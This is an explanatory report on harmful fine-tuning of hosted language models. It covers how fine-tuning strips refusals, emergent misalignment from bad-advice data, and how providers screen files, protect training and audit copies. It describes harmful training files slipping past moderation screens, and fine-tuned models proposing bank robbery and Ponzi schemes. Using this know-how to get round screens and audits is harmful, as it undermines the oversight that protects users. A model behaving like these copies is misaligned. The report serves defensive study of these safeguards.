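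The researchers then examined how the model chooses its first word. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and the internal values after each layer can be translated into the words they make most likely. In the fine-tuned model, the signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer, much as it had before fine-tuning, but the signal for complying rose earlier and ended up stronger. Starting the answer with a fixed refusal phrase halved the harmfulness rate without any change to the weights, which would be unlikely if the model had lost the ability to refuse.

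Guo and colleagues also measured how sensitive different parts of the model were to small weight changes. In part of the last layer, sensitivity for refusals rose 11.2-fold after training on harmless data, compared with 1.2-fold for answers to science questions. Accuracy on the science questions fell by only about 10%. These results support both main explanations, that the model's knowledge stays largely in place and that a small change near the output decides whether its answer starts with a refusal. The detailed analysis used models that the researchers had safety-trained themselves, and that training may be easier to undo than a large company's.

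### Bad code that makes a model malicious

Besides removing a model's refusals, fine-tuning can make it volunteer harmful advice to people who asked for nothing harmful, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, whose weights OpenAI does not release, on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with code that contained a security hole. The fine-tuned model gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

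Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They tested their models on 44 questions from Betley and colleagues and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people or promoted something illegal or unethical. They made training sets of 6,000 questions each on health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, maths and science, and had GPT-4o write correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers for each set. Training on either kind of wrong answer produced broad misalignment in every subject, while training on the correct answers did not. A GPT-4o copy trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money.

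Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. Screening training data for violent or sexual content would not flag a subtly wrong answer about brake pads.

The loss of refusals does not explain the effect. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) also treats loss of refusals and misaligned behaviour as distinct failures and measures them separately.

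The effect also appears in open models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, and the model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%. Turner and colleagues, whose work Wang and colleagues summarise, reached a 40% rate in a model with 14 billion weights while 99% of its answers stayed coherent. Turner's group also produced the effect by applying a rank-1 LoRA correction, the smallest LoRA allows, to a single table of weights.

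Wang and colleagues start their explanation with pre-training. A model that learns to predict web text also learns to imitate the kinds of people who write it or appear in it, including villains and con artists. When the model is later trained on bad advice, becoming more like one of these characters can be easier than learning thousands of separate mistakes, and the model then picks up the character's other habits too.

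To test this, they used a method that breaks GPT-4o's internal values into about 2.1 million features, each ideally representing one recognisable idea. They looked for features that became more active after training on bad data, then strengthened or weakened them. The feature with the strongest effect responds to speech by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. Its activity also separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one.

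Several papers support this account. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models and produced misalignment rates of up to 62% by strengthening one of these features. When they searched a million web documents for text that activated the features, they kept finding stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified the relevant internal directions before training any misaligned model, so the fine-tuning did not create them. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used a model's internal values before fine-tuning to predict how misaligned its answers to particular questions would become.

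Researchers still disagree about how robust the effect is. Wang and colleagues found that 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1% in the model trained on insecure code. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, also produced misalignment by fine-tuning, but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the data. The quick recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for answer length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* notes that measured rates of misalignment change substantially when a different model grades the same answers, and describes the cause of the effect as still contested.

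### Honest customers and unreadable intent

An ordinary business could cause some of these failures by accident. A software company might train a model on its own insecure code, or a garage might upload years of answers to customers, some of them wrong. But a few honest mistakes seem unlikely to cause broad misalignment. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, misalignment appeared only once about 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code was bad. Their bad answers also came from a model told to be wrong. With data written by people, they saw broad misalignment only when training made the model slightly incoherent or the model was slightly misaligned to begin with.

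Loss of refusals is a more realistic accident because it can happen without any bad examples in the training data. Narrower damage can result from very few. Pelrine and colleagues found that GPT-4 became biased against one politician after fine-tuning on a file in which biased answers about her made up less than 0.7% of the data. They warn that a customer who trains on conversations with its own users could include that many biased answers without noticing.

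A provider therefore cannot tell a customer's intent from the training file alone. Wang and colleagues point out that someone could deliberately upload incorrect data that looks innocent, and a careless company could upload the same file. Conversely, a firm building a tool to detect abusive messages has a good reason to upload examples of them.

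## Screening the training data

Before spending anything on training, a provider can search a customer's training file for harmful content and refuse to train on it. This check, called data screening, cannot determine the customer's intent. Providers differ in how much they tell customers about it, and outsiders have measured it only a few times.

### What the providers disclose

When OpenAI opened its service in August 2023, it described two checks on training data in *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates*. One was its Moderation API, a free tool that sorts text into categories of harm. The other was a system powered by GPT-4 that looked for examples in conflict with OpenAI's safety standards. OpenAI's current guide to supervised fine-tuning lists the 13 categories in which the company tests finished models but gives no such list for training files.

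Customers therefore learn the rules mainly from rejections. One customer posted the error message on OpenAI's developer forum under the title *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*. The message lists two possible reasons: the file has "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies", or the file is an attempt to create outputs that violate them. It does not specify which reason applied, which examples caused the rejection or how many violating examples are allowed.

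Microsoft discloses more, naming the four kinds of content it looks for. It does not publish its thresholds, and according to its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, customers cannot change them, even if they have their own settings for the filters on deployed models.

The four categories also cover fewer kinds of harm than the 11 that Qi and colleagues took from OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies. A file of polite, well-written answers about invoice fraud contains no violence, sex, hatred or self-harm, so none of the four would lead Microsoft to reject it. Microsoft may, however, screen for more than it lists.

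Google's published rules for training files mostly concern whether the training will work. Google Cloud's *Prepare supervised fine-tuning data for Gemini models* recommends starting with 100 examples and prioritizing quality over quantity. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google Cloud limits a file to 1 GB and each example to 131,072 tokens. Google may also screen the files for harmful content without describing this to customers.

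Anthropic offered fine-tuning of Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, through Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosting AI models from several companies. According to Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock*, the training data stays in the customer's own Amazon environment, and the fine-tuning technique preserves the model family's low risk of harmful outputs. The claim about low risk concerns the technique and doesn't establish which training examples Amazon would refuse. Unlike Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division (AWS) may bill customers for a fine-tuning job that fails its automated tests of the model's responses, according to AWS's *Abuse detection*.

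### How a classifier judges an example

A screening classifier is a model that reads a text and gives it a score for each category of harm. The provider sets a threshold for each category, and the classifier flags an example x when its score s(x) reaches the threshold t:

flag x if s(x) ≥ t

A lower threshold catches more harmful examples but also flags more harmless ones. Recall measures the share of harmful examples that the classifier flags, and precision measures the share of flagged examples that are harmful.

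OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives the precision of its public moderation tool in each category, averaged over all levels of recall, so that 1 is perfect. The current tool scored 0.950 for sexual content and 0.875 for violence, but 0.747 for advice on illegal acts, 0.673 for instructions for self-harm and 0.637 for threatening harassment. It therefore seems weaker on instructions, which someone misusing a model is likely to want, than on sexual or violent text, although the scores are not strictly comparable because they also depend on how common harmful text is in the test data. OpenAI ran the tests on public data in September 2024, so they are only a rough guide to how the tool would perform on customers' training files.

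The provider also needs a rule for when to reject a whole file. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless examples and its mistakes are independent. A file of 100 harmless examples then has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing at least one flagged example, and a file of 1,000 is almost certain to contain one. A provider that rejected every file with a flag would turn away most honest customers, so it has to tolerate a few flagged examples. OpenAI appears to do so, since its message refers to "too many examples". Any harmful examples among those tolerated are then used in training.

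Setting these limits is as much a business decision as a technical one. If screening misses a harmful file, the fine-tuned model may be harmful, and the provider's later checks have to catch it. A provider that wrongly rejects a file may lose the customer to another provider or to an open model.

### What the measurements show

Qi and colleagues published the first measurement in 2023, running several tools on the 100 openly harmful examples that had removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 17% of the questions and 21% of the answers. At a threshold of 0.7, Perspective flagged 4% and 17%, and Detoxify 6% and 27%. GPT-4, using the grading instructions from the harmfulness tests, gave all 100 examples the highest score for harm. The screen that OpenAI applied to the training file flagged none of them.

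GPT-4 flagged all 100 examples, but every example was harmful, so a judge that called everything harmful would have done as well. The test measured recall but not the false positive rate, which a provider needs to estimate how many honest customers it would reject by using this judge. The examples were also easy to detect because they were all openly harmful.

The gap between GPT-4's judgments and OpenAI's screen is still informative, because OpenAI had said that GPT-4 powered part of the screen, so it already had a model that could recognise the examples. Qi and colleagues suggest that OpenAI had set the screen to act only in much clearer cases. If so, OpenAI could have caught these files by changing the screen's instructions or thresholds, but it would have received more complaints.

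OpenAI seems to have tightened the screening for its stronger models. Pelrine and colleagues found that the GPT-4 service rejected openly harmful files that the GPT-3.5 service still accepted, as well as two datasets that other researchers had used to make GPT-3.5 reveal private email addresses. Stricter screening makes sense for a more capable model, because a harmful copy of it could do more damage. But OpenAI was still willing to train GPT-3.5 on data that it had recognised as harmful when screening for GPT-4.

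In September 2024 OpenAI also replaced its public moderation tool with one built on GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), it is more accurate, especially in languages other than English. Whether OpenAI uses the same model to screen training files is unclear. Several customers found that their files failed screening even though the public tool had flagged nothing in them.

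Those complaints are the main evidence about the screen for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. In the forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, a customer reported no trouble training GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples of content moderation but found it "effectively impossible" later. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, another customer complained that OpenAI had rejected a dataset a month after accepting it. Such posts suggest that the screen became stricter, but they cannot show whether it became better at telling harmful data from harmless data. A stricter threshold would produce the same complaints either way, customers who had no trouble rarely write about it, and readers cannot inspect the files.

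Harmful fine-tuning jobs have also passed the newer screens. A fair test would run a screen on many realistic files, both harmful and harmless, and count the harmful files it accepts and the harmless ones it rejects. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft gives these figures in its fine-tuning guide.

### Looking at the whole file

Better classifiers would not solve the problem, because they check examples one at a time, while a model learns from all of them together. Training minimises a penalty summed over all the examples, so many small effects in the same direction add up, even if each is negligible. Suppose a company trains a model on old job references. A reference that praises a man is unobjectionable, and so is one that criticises a woman. But if every man in the file is praised and every woman is criticised, the model will learn to discriminate, and a classifier that checks each reference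 separately cannot detect the pattern.

Refusals are harder to protect by screening. Ordinary instruction data can weaken them, as the previous section described, so even a perfect classifier for harmful examples would accept files that make a model less safe. Judging by the experiments of Guo and colleagues, deleting the worst rows would not reliably help either.

A provider can instead have a language model review the file as a whole. Egler and colleagues tested this with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which investigated each fine-tuning job and gave it a risk score from 0 to 10. The model audited each job 20 times. Eight of the jobs were harmful, chosen because their examples look harmless one by one. The other five were harmless and included general instructions, protein data, text in Kashmiri and insecure code written for teaching.

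With access only to the training data, the auditor detected 23.1% of the harmful jobs at a false positive rate of 1%, and 43.1% at a rate of 5%. This is real progress for jobs that ordinary content filters cannot detect at all, but a provider could not rely on it alone. If a service handled 10,000 jobs and ten were malicious, the auditor at the 1% setting would flag about 100 honest customers and two malicious ones. That might be good enough to choose files for a person to review, but not to reject them automatically.

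The auditor read the training file one line at a time and could stop whenever it thought it had enough evidence, so it might never reach the relevant lines. The researchers therefore gave a summary of the entire file to an auditor that could also question the model before and after fine-tuning. Other copies of a language model wrote the summary section by section. The summary raised the auditor's detection rate at 1% false positives from 20.3% to 43.7%.

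These rates are imprecise because each version of the auditor was tested on only 100 audits of harmless jobs, so a false positive rate of 1% means one false alarm. A couple of harmless audits with high scores can raise the threshold and sharply lower the detection rate. When the researchers gave the auditor with the summary a benchmark of harmful requests that it could adapt to each job, its detection rate at 1% fell to 4.2%. When they also gave it a tool for running code, the rate rose to 56.2%, the best result. At a 5% false positive rate, the same two versions detected 59.5% and 60.1%, which suggests that the gap at 1% came more from a few unusual scores on harmless jobs than from the tools.

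Egler and colleagues think some of those odd scores came from the auditor detecting real, unintended damage to the harmless models. Whether that counts as a false positive depends on the purpose of the screen. A provider looking for malicious customers would want to ignore such damage, while one that wants safe models would want to warn the customer.

### What screening costs customers

A provider has to process the full text of an example to judge it, and the data that make fine-tuning worth paying for are often confidential, such as contracts, patient letters and customer complaints. Qi and colleagues listed privacy and intellectual property among the drawbacks of screening. Reviewing the file as a whole increases the exposure, because the provider also looks for connections between records.

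Providers make promises about what data they keep and how they use it. OpenAI said in 2023 that customers own the data they send for fine-tuning and that no organisation uses it to train other models. ITPro's *Fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo opens door for company-specific models, GPT-4 level performance* reported that OpenAI kept the data for up to 30 days to check for abuse. A user in the forum thread *Fine-tuning flagged Moderation Policy customization* quoted OpenAI's terms as requiring customers to sign a healthcare agreement before processing protected health information.

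Microsoft promises to retain less. It runs the checks in a private workspace for each customer, in the same region as the customer's service, and does not store training data to do so. It records only whether the finished model may go into use. Microsoft also says that it does not share customers' logs or content with the companies whose models it hosts, so OpenAI would not see the files that customers use to train its models there. These limits protect customers, but they probably make abuse harder to investigate, because a provider that keeps only its verdicts has little to re-examine if it later learns that a certain kind of file was harmful.

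Screening also burdens customers such as hospitals, police forces and social networks, whose training data may have to contain threats or reports of self-harm. AWS admits that safety mechanisms can't tell malicious intent from legitimate business need, such as when police analysts read threats, health workers process notes on people in crisis, or moderators review users' reports. AWS was writing about refusals and filters on models in use, but a classifier given only a training example has even less information, because it has none about what the finished model is for.

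Customers whose files are rejected often have to guess why. In the thread *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, one customer described cutting a file from 120 lines to 15 before OpenAI accepted it, and removing some lines about politics by hand. Others tried to clean their data with OpenAI's public moderation tool. Cohen (2024), in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, described doing this with a GPT-4o training file that had failed the violence check on Microsoft's service. The rules also seem to change without notice. Lin (2025), in *The provided data failed validation. contains CAPTCHA*, asked why Microsoft's service had begun to reject images for containing CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors. A support moderator could say only that OpenAI had "likely" made its detection stricter.

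Providers have a reason for this secrecy, since a published threshold would show malicious customers exactly how far they could go. Approving particular customers for looser screening would avoid that problem. Microsoft already lets some organisations loosen the filters on models in use. Ayala (2025) wrote *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* on behalf of one such organisation, whose training job had failed because of violent content. The error message gave a count of 70, and the organisation needed those examples for the classifier it was building. Ayala asked whether its approval could extend to the training data. Under Microsoft's published rules it could not, because the training checks use the same fixed thresholds for every customer.

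## Protecting the model during training and testing it before use

Once a customer's file passes screening, the provider trains a copy of the model on it and controls nearly every part of that step. It can add its own examples to the customer's, change the loss that training minimises, or correct the weights afterwards. It can then test the finished copy before the customer may use it. Researchers have measured defences for the training step in some detail, though mostly on small open models. Outsiders know much less about how well the providers' own tests work.

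### Adding safety examples to the customer's file

Ordinary fine-tuning does not reward the model for continuing to refuse. A provider can supply that reward by mixing in safety examples, which pair harmful requests with refusals. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, write the combined objective as

α · E[−log p(refusal | harmful request)] + (1 − α) · E[−log p(customer's answer | customer's question)]

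E is the average over the examples, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the safety examples count.

In 2023, Qi and colleagues tested mixing safety examples into the training data through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples had raised its harmfulness rate to 91.8%. When they added 100 safety examples, the rate was 23.0%. The model fully answered about 76 of the 330 test requests instead of 303, but it had answered only about 6 before any fine-tuning. The safety examples also made up half of the training file. A provider does not know how many harmful examples a customer's file contains, so it cannot know how many safety examples it would need to balance them.

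The protection also wears off as training continues. Zhang, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, on 100 harmful examples and measured the share of harmful requests it answered after 5, 10 and 20 passes. The original model answered 1.5%.

| Training method | 5 passes | 10 passes | 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.5% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Mixing in safety examples | 25.4% | 36.3% | 64.7% |
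| Lisa, which alternates between safety data and customer data | 12.0% | 26.5% | 55.8% |
| DeepAlign, based on Qi, Panda and colleagues' work on the first tokens of an answer | 4.6% | 10.8% | 26.4% |

Customers choose the number of passes, and ten is not unusual, since OpenAI uses ten in its own example job. A provider that relied on mixing would have to cap the passes or add more safety examples to longer jobs. Mixing helped less when the training data was harmless. After five passes over a set of database queries, the model answered 28.5% of harmful requests with ordinary fine-tuning and 20.0% with mixing.

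Zhang, Ma and colleagues attribute the erosion to the directions in which the safety examples and the customer's examples push the weights. For each batch, training computes a gradient, which lists how a small change in each weight would alter the penalty. The gradients from safety examples lay mostly along a few directions. In Llama, ten directions accounted for 85% of the safety gradient's strength, compared with 45% for maths problems and 35% for code. The customer's gradient often pointed partly against the safety gradient, even when the customer's data were harmless. Adding the two gradients reduces the conflict, but the weights can still drift in the unsafe direction with each pass.

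At each step, their alternative computes the gradient of a single safety example and checks whether the customer's gradient opposes it. If so, it subtracts the part of the customer's gradient that lies along the main safety directions. Otherwise it leaves the step unchanged. After five passes over the 100 harmful examples, Llama answered 1.9% of harmful requests. Scores on maths and database queries stayed within half a point of ordinary fine-tuning. On the harmful data, the method preserved a model's existing refusals but did not add any. Mistral-7B, which answered 23.6% of the requests before fine-tuning, answered 24.0% afterwards.

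### Penalising a warning sign inside the model

*Surgery* also changes the training step, but it uses the model's attention to detect signs of harmful learning. Each layer of a language model contains many attention heads, which determine how much each token draws on the others. Many heads put a large share of their attention on one token, usually the first in the text, even if that token means little. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. The share of attention a head puts on the sink varies with the head and the text the model is processing.

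The provider needs two small collections of its own. One pairs harmful requests with harmful answers, and the other pairs harmful requests with refusals. For each head h, the software calculates the average attention that the other tokens pay to the sink, first on the harmful answers and then on the refusals. The difference is the head's sink divergence:

d_h = a_h(harmful answers) − a_h(refusals)

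The researchers propose that heads with a positive d_h are the ones that learn harmful behaviour. Training therefore minimises

f(w) + λ · (1/H) · Σ_h max(0, d_h)

Here f(w) is the ordinary penalty on the customer's examples, H is the number of heads, and λ, which was 300 in the main experiments, sets the strength of the extra term. A head with a negative divergence adds nothing to the extra term. In each step, the software takes one batch from the customer's file and one from each of the provider's collections, calculates both penalties, and adjusts the weights to reduce their sum.

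The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence that the method works. In a model trained with Lisa, the number of heads with a positive divergence rose only from 553 to 580 as the harmful share of the data increased from zero to half. The researchers also switched off groups of heads, but the paper says in one place that switching off the positive heads made the model more harmful and in others that it made the model less harmful.

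The researchers tested the method on Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuning each model for five passes on a file of 900 maths problems and 100 harmful examples. A classifier then judged whether each model's answers to new harmful requests were unsafe. For Llama, 27.6% of answers were unsafe after ordinary fine-tuning, 14.8% with Lisa, the best of six earlier defences, and 8.9% with *Surgery*. Llama also solved 68.5% of maths problems with *Surgery*, against 64.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. Qwen lost one point of accuracy, and its unsafe share fell from 27.3% to 11.3%. Gemma's accuracy was 77% with both *Surgery* and ordinary fine-tuning, though four of the other defences raised it above 80%. *Surgery* added about three minutes to an 11-minute job and used 5% more memory.

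How well *Surgery* works depends heavily on the learning rate and λ. At ten times the standard learning rate, Llama's unsafe share rose to 23.3% even with *Surgery*, and the model solved only 6.2% of the maths problems. At a tenth of the standard rate, its unsafe share was 1.5%, but its accuracy was 19.4%, against 47.7% for ordinary fine-tuning. OpenAI lets customers set a multiplier on the learning rate, so a provider using *Surgery* would have to restrict that choice. It would also have to find a suitable λ for each model, since raising λ from 300 to 500 hardly changed Llama but nearly doubled Qwen's unsafe share, from 11.3% to 22.2%.

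### Holding risky batches close to the original model

A provider can also penalise the copy for moving away from the original model. A strong penalty protects refusals but prevents the model from learning the customer's task, while a weak one does the reverse. The method in *Learning to Stay Safe*, called adaptive regularization, varies the strength from batch to batch:

penalty = (1 − β) · (penalty on the customer's answers) + β · (distance from the original model)

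β = 0.1 + 0.8 · s

The risk score s runs from 0 for a harmless batch to 1 for a clearly harmful one. The distance measures how far the copy's next-token probabilities have moved from the original's, much like the position-by-position comparison that Qi, Panda and colleagues used. β is 0.1 for a harmless batch, so the copy mostly learns from the customer's data, and 0.9 for a harmful one, so training mostly keeps the copy close to the original.

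The researchers tried two ways of producing s. In one, a separate language model, gpt-oss-20b, reads answers and grades how harmful they are. In the other, a simple classifier examines the original model's internal values just before that model would begin to answer. The classifier needs no generated text, and it ranked a harmful request above a harmless one more than 90% of the time in every model family tested. The software can calculate and store the original model's predictions for the whole file before training starts, so it doesn't have to run a second model at each step.

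The tests covered five open models with 3 to 8 billion weights. The harshest test trained them on 300 harmful examples alone for 20 passes. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models answered 96% to 97% of harmful requests. With adaptive regularization, they answered 1.7% to 9.1%, close to their rates before fine-tuning. With Qi, Panda and colleagues' method, which constrains the first few tokens, they answered 4.3% to 14.0%. The results held up when the researchers hid harmful examples in a larger set of everyday instructions, with the harmful examples making up 1% to 9% of the file. The models then answered at most 9% of harmful requests, compared with 63% to 95% after ordinary fine-tuning.

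Adaptive regularization was less effective against training files without overtly harmful text. Two Qwen models answered 22.8% and 20.7% of harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning on 100 such examples, and adaptive regularization reduced those rates only to 16.0% and 15.8%. This is probably because the risk score was built to recognise harmful requests, and such files contain little for it to detect.

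The paper calls the loss of usefulness negligible, which slightly understates it. The protected models scored lower than ordinarily fine-tuned ones on everyday instructions in 21 of 25 comparisons, by up to six percentage points. They did better on maths, but that comparison is hard to interpret because ordinary fine-tuning on maths problems had made four of the five models worse at maths, a result few customers would want.

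The classifier version took no longer than ordinary fine-tuning, and the version with a separate grader took 17.5% longer. Both doubled peak memory use. The stored predictions take up about 74 GB for 300 long examples. At that rate, 10,000 such examples would need about 2.5 TB, so a provider with large customers would probably run the original model alongside the copy instead of storing predictions.

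### Comparing defences, and repairing a model afterwards

The ranking of these methods differs between papers. In the *Surgery* experiments, Lisa protected Llama better than constraining the first tokens did (14.8% against 17.6%). In the *Learning to Stay Safe* experiments, Lisa left the models answering 63% to 69% of harmful requests, and constraining the first tokens worked far better. The experiments used different files, one a tenth harmful and the other entirely harmful, and different numbers of passes. Each group of researchers also has a reason to tune its own method more carefully than its rivals'. A provider would need to repeat the comparison on its own models with the settings it offers customers.

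Another approach repairs the model after training. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned damaged models for ten more passes on a single safety example, a question about bypassing system security followed by a short refusal. They chose it from 256 candidates, looking for examples that restored refusals without changing the model's performance on the customer's task. After training on 100 harmful examples, Llama-3-8B answered 95.5% of harmful requests, and after the repair it answered none. Mistral-7B went from 98.5% to 16.4% and Qwen2.5-7B from 98.8% to 10.0%, slightly below their original rates.

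This fits the idea that safety training is a thin layer over abilities that remain intact. If ten examples can remove the layer, a few may be able to restore it. A repaired copy could presumably lose its refusals again just as easily, and OpenAI lets customers start a new job from a copy they fine-tuned earlier. The provider would therefore have to repeat the repair at the end of every job.

The repair also has smaller drawbacks than most alternatives. Zhang, He and colleagues compared eight methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning on database queries had raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 0% to 15.4%. BackdoorAlign, which attaches a hidden marker to safety examples, lowered that share to 6.9%, but accuracy on the customer's task fell from 99.4% to 91.5%. STAR-DSS, which adjusts the penalty token by token, brought the share to zero with almost no loss of accuracy, but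 took 2.45 extra hours of computing. The single-example repair achieved the same result in about a minute.

Scores on database queries and exam questions cannot show whether a model has started to refuse legitimate questions on sensitive subjects. A repair that teaches a model to refuse more could hurt a poison control centre or a company that moderates threats.

### Whether providers use these defences

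Customers cannot see which training algorithm a provider runs, and researchers ran most of these experiments on open models on their own machines. The results from OpenAI's service suggest that if OpenAI used a defence of this kind, it was not strong enough. When Zhang, He and colleagues used the service to fine-tune GPT-4.1 on ordinary database queries, the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 0% to 12.4%. They then repaired the fine-tuned model through the same service with ten safety examples, the fewest OpenAI accepts. This repair, which OpenAI could have run on every job, returned the share to 0% and lowered accuracy on the database queries only from 100% to 99.8%.

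The beta setting in preference fine-tuning is the one control OpenAI offers customers that resembles these methods. It keeps a copy closer to its earlier behaviour, but the customer chooses the value, so it helps careful customers without stopping malicious ones.

A provider may also have good reasons to avoid strong protection. For example, a company that trains a classifier of violent messages needs the model to process the content that the defence treats as risky. Setting β to 0.9 would largely prevent the model from learning the task the company is paying for.

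### The providers' own tests before release

OpenAI withholds a fine-tuned model if too many of its answers fail in any of 13 categories, and Microsoft also tests for harmful answers before release. Neither company publishes its pass marks, and OpenAI does not say how many questions it asks.

A provider has a statistical reason to set lenient pass marks. If a harmless copy has a 1% chance of failing each of 13 categories, and the failures are independent, it has a 12% chance (1 − 0.99¹³) of failing at least one. About one honest customer in eight would then pay for a model and not receive it, unless the provider repeated the test or relaxed the thresholds.

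The published evidence suggests that OpenAI's test lets a good deal of harmful behavior through. The researchers were able to use the copy of GPT-4.1 that answered 12.4% of harmful requests, so either OpenAI tolerates that level or its test questions differ from theirs. Egler and colleagues also obtained all eight of their harmful copies from OpenAI's service, using GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. But they selected those eight because they worked, so the number doesn't show how many other harmful copies OpenAI blocked.

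A fixed list of questions, however long, can also miss what the customer who trained a copy is able to get from it. Egler and colleagues gave their harmful copies the standard set of 330 harmful requests, and many of the copies appeared relatively safe. When the researchers adapted the same requests to what each copy had seen in training, the copies answered far more of them. Pelrine and colleagues' prompting aid had exposed the same kind of gap in GPT-4. Asking every copy the same questions is still useful because it measures how the copy treats ordinary users.

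### An auditor that investigates each job

Egler and colleagues' auditor is Claude Sonnet 4 with a set of tools, and it chooses which ones to use and in what order. It can read the training data, put its own questions to the model as it was before and after training, and compare the two sets of answers. It can also run the 330 requests in standard or adapted form and write small programs.

The auditor typically starts by reading a few training examples and guessing what they might teach the model. It then asks the original and fine-tuned models the same question. If the original refuses and the fine-tuned model complies, the difference must come from the customer's training. The auditor then looks for more evidence and writes a report with a risk score from 0 to 10. It is instructed to check whether the fine-tuned model refuses harmful requests, whether its harmful answers are specific enough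 to be useful, whether it responds harmfully to innocent questions, and whether any problem is confined to one subject.

The researchers ran more than 1,400 audits in total. Each version of the auditor examined each job 20 times, using the same eight harmful and five harmless jobs as the tests on training data alone. OpenAI's public moderation tool had flagged nothing in most of the harmful files. The researchers then set a threshold on the risk score and counted how many audits of harmful jobs reached it.

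| What the auditor could use | Detection with no false positives | Detection at 1% false positives | Detection at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models only | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| The standard 330 requests only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data, questions and adapted requests | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
| Training data and questions, with ten audits and a supervisor | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

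At a 1% false positive rate, the auditor's best detection rate was 56.2% (90 of 160 audits of harmful jobs), counting only scores of 9 or 10 as detections. It detected each of the eight harmful jobs at least once, but some far more reliably than others, so a malicious customer's chance of being caught may differ greatly from 56%.

Knowing the training data improved detection the most. An auditor that could only question the two models found almost nothing, because it did not know what to ask. Running the standard requests, the method closest to a fixed test, detected about a fifth of the harmful jobs. In the supervised version, another auditor received the reports from ten separate audits and could read their full records and investigate further. With the same two tools and no false positives, a single auditor detected 5.6% of the harmful jobs, while the supervised version detected 49.4%.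 Individual audits sometimes focus too much on a few examples, which the supervisor can correct for.

Not all of the auditor's apparent mistakes on harmless jobs were wrong. The Kashmiri copy did occasionally answer harmful requests, although its answers were neither very helpful nor very coherent. The auditor gave the protein job high scores because it mistook the material for false medical information. Egler and colleagues also point out that a strong enough auditor can get harmful answers out of a harmless copy, so stronger auditors might raise more false alarms.

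The results also depended on the auditor's underlying model. With only the training data and questions, OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6% of harmful jobs at a 1% false positive rate and Claude Sonnet 4 detected 20.3%. Qwen 2.5 72B gave harmless jobs suitably low scores but could not draw out the harmful behaviour. An audit in that simple set-up took about 24 turns and cost about $1, while the fine-tuning jobs cost $120 on average. The versions that detect more cost more, and the researchers do not expect the current auditor to be good enough for a provider to deploy. They failed to distract it with misleading training data, but they think a skilled opponent might succeed.

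### Ten harmful jobs among 10,000

Take again a service that handles 10,000 jobs, of which 10 are harmful. The auditor with all its tools would flag 56.2% of the harmful jobs, which is about 6 instead of the 2 it would find from the training data alone. It would still flag 1% of the 9,990 harmless ones, which is about 100. Only one flagged job in 19 would be harmful. The general formula for the share of flagged jobs that are harmful is

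share = π·r / (π·r + (1 − π)·f)

where π is the proportion of all jobs that are harmful, r is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate. If 100 of the 10,000 jobs were harmful, the share would rise from 5% to 36%.

A provider that automatically blocked every flagged job would turn away about 100 honest customers to stop 6 malicious ones, so it would need people to review the 106 flagged jobs. At an hour each, that is almost three weeks of work for one person. The auditor's report gives the reviewer a place to start, but the reviewer still has to read data that the customer may regard as confidential, and would need to know some biology to clear the protein job or read Kashmiri to clear the language job. Reviewers would never see the 4 harmful jobs that the auditor didn't flag, so the resulting copies of the model would go into use, and only monitoring could catch them.

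Relaxing the threshold would add far more false alarms than detections. At a 5% false positive rate, the auditor detects 60.1% of harmful jobs, still about 6 out of 10, while the number of honest customers under review rises from 100 to 500. Better detection alone would not help much. An auditor that caught all 10 harmful jobs at a 1% false positive rate would still flag ten honest customers for each malicious one. If the detection rate stayed at 56.2% and the false positive rate fell to 0.1%, reviewers would examine about 16 jobs, 6 of them harmful.

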